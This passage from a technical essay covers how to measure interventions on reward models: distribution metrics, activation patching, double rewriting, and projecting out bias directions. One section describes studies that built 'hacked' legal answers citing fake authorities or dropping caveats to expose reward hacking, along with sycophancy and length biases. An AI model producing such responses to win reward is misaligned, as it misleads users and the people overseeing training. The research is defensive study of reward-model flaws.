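An edit can also change the distribution over scores without changing its mean. Suppose a nine-bin head puts all its probability on 5 before an edit, and half on 1 and half on 9 afterward. The expected score is 5 both times, so a scalar head that had learned the mean perfectly would show no effect. The categorical head would show that the edit had an effect, although the new spread could have several causes.

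Besides the expected score, a researcher could read three other quantities from the bins:

- The log-odds of passing a threshold compare the total probability of the bins at or above a cutoff with the total below it. If an intervention adds $c$ to every logit at or above the cutoff, these log-odds rise by exactly $c$.
- The KL divergence measures how much the probabilities changed, bin by bin.
- The earth mover's distance is the least total work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is probability times the distance it travels.

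The table compares them on three changes. The head starts with probability 0.92 on bin 5 and 0.01 on each of the others, because exact zeros would make the KL divergence infinite. Each change moves the large block of probability and leaves 0.01 in every other bin. The threshold is 7.

| Main block moves from 5 to | Expected score | Log-odds of 7 or more | KL divergence | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
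| 6 | +0.91 | 0 | 4.11 | 0.91 |
| 9 | +3.64 | +6.23 | 4.11 | 3.64 |
| Half to 1, half to 9 | 0 | +3.42 | 4.08 | 3.64 |

The KL divergence is the same for a move of one bin and a move of four, because it ignores the order of the bins. It also has no sign, so it can't distinguish an improvement from a decline. The threshold log-odds don't change for the move from 5 to 6 but show a large improvement for the split, because they ignore how far below 7 the other half fell.

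The expected score and the earth mover's distance work best as a pair. If $F_k$ and $G_k$ are the probabilities of scoring $k$ or less before and after the change, then for bins one point apart

$$\Delta\hat{V} = \sum_k (F_k - G_k), \qquad \text{EMD} = \sum_k \lvert F_k - G_k\rvert$$

The distance is never smaller than the size of the change in the expected score. When the two are equal, as in the first two rows, probability moved in only one direction. A distance of 3.64 with no change in the expected score means that upward and downward moves cancelled out.

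### What activation patching has taught about metrics

Interpretability researchers faced the same choice with ordinary language models, whose outputs are also softmax distributions. In a typical experiment, they run a model on "The Colosseum is in", replace one component's activations with those from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", and see how far the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. They can measure the shift as a change in the probability of "Paris" or in the difference between the two cities' logits.

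Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most. Components add to the hidden vector, so a component can easily add 2 to a logit, but whether that raises the probability by 1 percentage point or 40 depends on the rest of the network. They still recommend computing several metrics, since each misses some effects.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) measured how much the choice of metric matters. They patched feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and compared the total effect at the last token of the subject with that at its middle tokens. The effect at the last token was 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference.

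Probability also failed to detect a component that made the model worse. GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", and two of its attention heads are known to make the right answer less likely. In the corrupted run, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, which was too little to meet the cutoff for detection. The logit difference has no lower bound, and it detected both heads.

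The expected score of a categorical reward model also has a floor. On a scale from 1 to 5, a response that scores 1.05 can lose at most 0.05, so an edit that makes it much worse looks harmless. Measuring the change in log-odds avoids this problem.

Damage to the network can also be mistaken for a real effect. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that breaks the model tends to even out its probabilities, which raises the logit difference if the model was favouring the wrong answer. In a nine-bin reward model, evening out the probabilities would pull the expected score towards 5, so random damage would raise the scores of bad responses and lower those of good ones. The distribution would also become much wider, which is a sign of damage that a scalar head does not show.

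### Why the effect depends on where the network starts

Saturation can also make one component seem to have two different effects. In the same two-bin head, if components A and B each add 2 to the top bin's logit, adding A alone raises the score from 0.50 to 0.88, an effect of 0.38. When both are active, the score is 0.98, and removing A lowers it to 0.88, an effect of only 0.10. In log-odds, A's effect is 2 in both cases.

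Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference between these two measurements an interaction. They prove that it is zero when the map from the activations to the readout is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), and that its size is bounded by how sharply the map curves and how far the activations move. At the last layer, a scalar score is affine in the hidden vector if the rescaling is fixed, so A and B would add. The softmax in a categorical head introduces curvature at this point.

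Making the readout linear removes only the interactions that the readout itself creates. In GPT-2 small, one of the attention heads that copy the correct name had an effect of 2.58 when the researchers added its activations to the corrupted run, but only 0.29 when they removed them from the normal run. Other heads evidently compensate for much of the loss when this head is removed. The same can happen inside a reward model with a scalar head. This is a better reason than Nadaf's experiment to expect contributions and causal effects to differ.

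### Changing the text

Many interventions edit the response instead of the network, but it is hard to change only one thing about the text. If a researcher asks GPT-4o to make a negative film review positive, it will often fix the typos too, and the score then reflects both changes.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) solve this by rewriting twice. They turn the negative review into a positive one, turn that rewrite back into a negative one, and compare the two rewrites. Suppose the original, which has typos, scores 2.0, the positive rewrite scores 3.5, and the second, negative rewrite scores 2.8. Comparing the original with the positive rewrite gives an effect of 1.5. Comparing the two rewrites, which are both free of typos, gives 0.7, so the other 0.8 came from fixing the typos.

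The proof that double rewriting gives the right average effect assumes that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the attribute under study. A saturating output breaks the second assumption. Suppose a two-bin head gives the original review log-odds of 1, positive sentiment adds 1, and clean spelling adds 2. Making the original review positive would raise its score from 0.73 to 0.88, a gain of 0.15. With double rewriting, both versions have clean spelling, so the scores are 0.95 and 0.98, and the measured gain is 0.03, a fifth of the true effect. In log-odds, the gain would be 1 in both cases. Scalar scores can also violate the assumption, because they are linear in the last hidden vector but not in the features of the text.

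Reward models score on very different scales, so comparing effects across models requires a common unit. A 0.1 increase from an edit would be trivial for Skywork but very large for ArmoRM, whose average gap between preferred and rejected responses was at most 0.10 in Nadaf's study.

Fein and colleagues avoided the problem of scale by counting how often one response scored higher than the other. To test for length bias, they gave five reward models pairs of answers to school maths problems, one incorrect and one correct. The correct answer was either concise (171 words on average) or verbose (477). The oldest model favoured verbose answers. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose right one more often than they should, probably because their developers had tried to train length bias out of them.

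Beginning a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average. Each of the five models also preferred the user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time on questions it had answered correctly without a hint.

Counting which answer wins makes reward models comparable but discards the size of each effect. If a correct answer leads by 3 and hedging lowers its score by 2, it still wins and the count doesn't change, even though training a policy on those scores would strongly discourage hedging.

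### Removing a bias at the last layer

Once researchers have found a direction for a bias, they can try to remove that direction from the last hidden vector, $\mathbf{h}$. To find the direction, Fein and colleagues average the last hidden vectors of, say, verbose and concise answers separately, take the difference between the two averages, and scale it to length 1. If $\mathbf{p}$ is this direction, they replace $\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$ before passing the result to the head.

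Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit the head's weights instead. For a scalar head the two methods are the same operation, because

$$\mathbf{w}^\top\bigl(\mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}\bigr) = \bigl(\mathbf{w} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{p})\,\mathbf{p}\bigr)^\top\mathbf{h}$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. At $\alpha = 1$ the score no longer depends on the direction at all. The same deletion would work on a categorical head, applied to every bin's weights, since none of the logits would then depend on $\mathbf{p}$. But the resulting change in the expected score would vary with the response's distribution, so it would be harder to tell from the scores how much bias had been there.

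The correction worked for simple biases. Fein and colleagues picked the best of 64 answers to each of 512 chatbot prompts, and their edit cut the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.10 to 0.04. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The correction failed for sycophancy, because an edit that made the models agree less with wrong suggestions also made them agree less with right ones. The effect also depended on the edit's strength, $\alpha$. In a test of whether the models preferred statements of high confidence when an answer was correct, one model's correlation between stated confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at $\alpha = 1$ but fell to 0.01 at $\alpha = 1.5$.

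Liu and colleagues targeted more elaborate flaws. They assembled 1,203 pairs of a good response and a "hacked" one. Many of the hacked responses were legal answers that GPT-5-mini had rewritten to cite fake authorities, skip a reasoning step or drop a necessary caveat, with little change in length. For each of eight scalar reward models, they took the three or four legal categories where the model did worst, found the directions that separated hacked from good responses in the pairs it misranked, and edited the head. Averaged over the models, the good response scored higher in 62% of pairs in those categories before the edit and 86% after it, compared with 70% after fine-tuning that included the same training pairs. (These averages come from the paper's results for each model, and its introduction gives a slightly smaller gain.) In the other categories, the average rose only from 80% to 81%.

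The best edit strengths ranged from 1.1 to 2.5. A strength above 1 reverses a preference instead of just removing it, so every edited model penalized the features it used to reward. This helps on a test where the worse response always has those features, but it could do harm elsewhere. On the hard part of RM-Bench, one model's maths score fell from 36.2% to 28.9%, although its overall average improved. Neither team used its corrected rewards to train a policy.

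Earlier layers offer more precise targets, but the simple algebra no longer applies. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) intervened at layer 12 with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features. Steering these features worked best against planted trigger phrases, which activate a few features strongly. It worked less well when paraphrasing had changed the model's preference, because the cause was spread over many features. Steering the raw activations worked less well than either of the paper's two sparse-autoencoder methods and lowered RewardBench 2 scores more.

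### Effects on a discretized reward

Grouping scores after the model computes them discards information that either head would have shown. As with padding and a binary reward, an edit changes the reward only if it moves the score across a cutoff, and then by a whole level. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same fault in accuracy and other discrete metrics. These metrics can make a component that matters look useless because its effect alone doesn't cross the threshold, or make one contributor among many look like the only cause because its effect was the last one needed to cross it.

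Averaging discretized scores over many responses recovers the size of an effect if the underlying scores are spread evenly between cutoffs one point apart. An edit that adds 0.1 to every underlying score then moves a tenth of the responses up one level, which gives the correct average gain of 0.1. But each response gains either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so estimating the average to within about 0.01 takes 900 responses. The continuous score would show the same effect in a single response. If the scores are spread unevenly, the average can be wrong. For example, the measured effect is 0.6 if 60% of the scores lie less than 0.1 below a cutoff, and zero if none do.

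The change in level is still the right measure for predicting what training on discretized rewards will encourage, but the continuous score is better for finding out what the reward model has learned.

Reward clustering, the method of Viswanathan and colleagues, makes the effect of an edit harder to read because a response's level also depends on the rest of its batch. In the earlier example, responses A, B, C and D scored 6.0, 5.5, 4.9 and 2.0 and received rewards of 2, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose an edit improves C and raises its score to 5.1. B is now closer to C than to A, so the algorithm groups B with C instead of A. The rewards become 2, 1, 1 and 0, so B's reward falls and C's stays the same.
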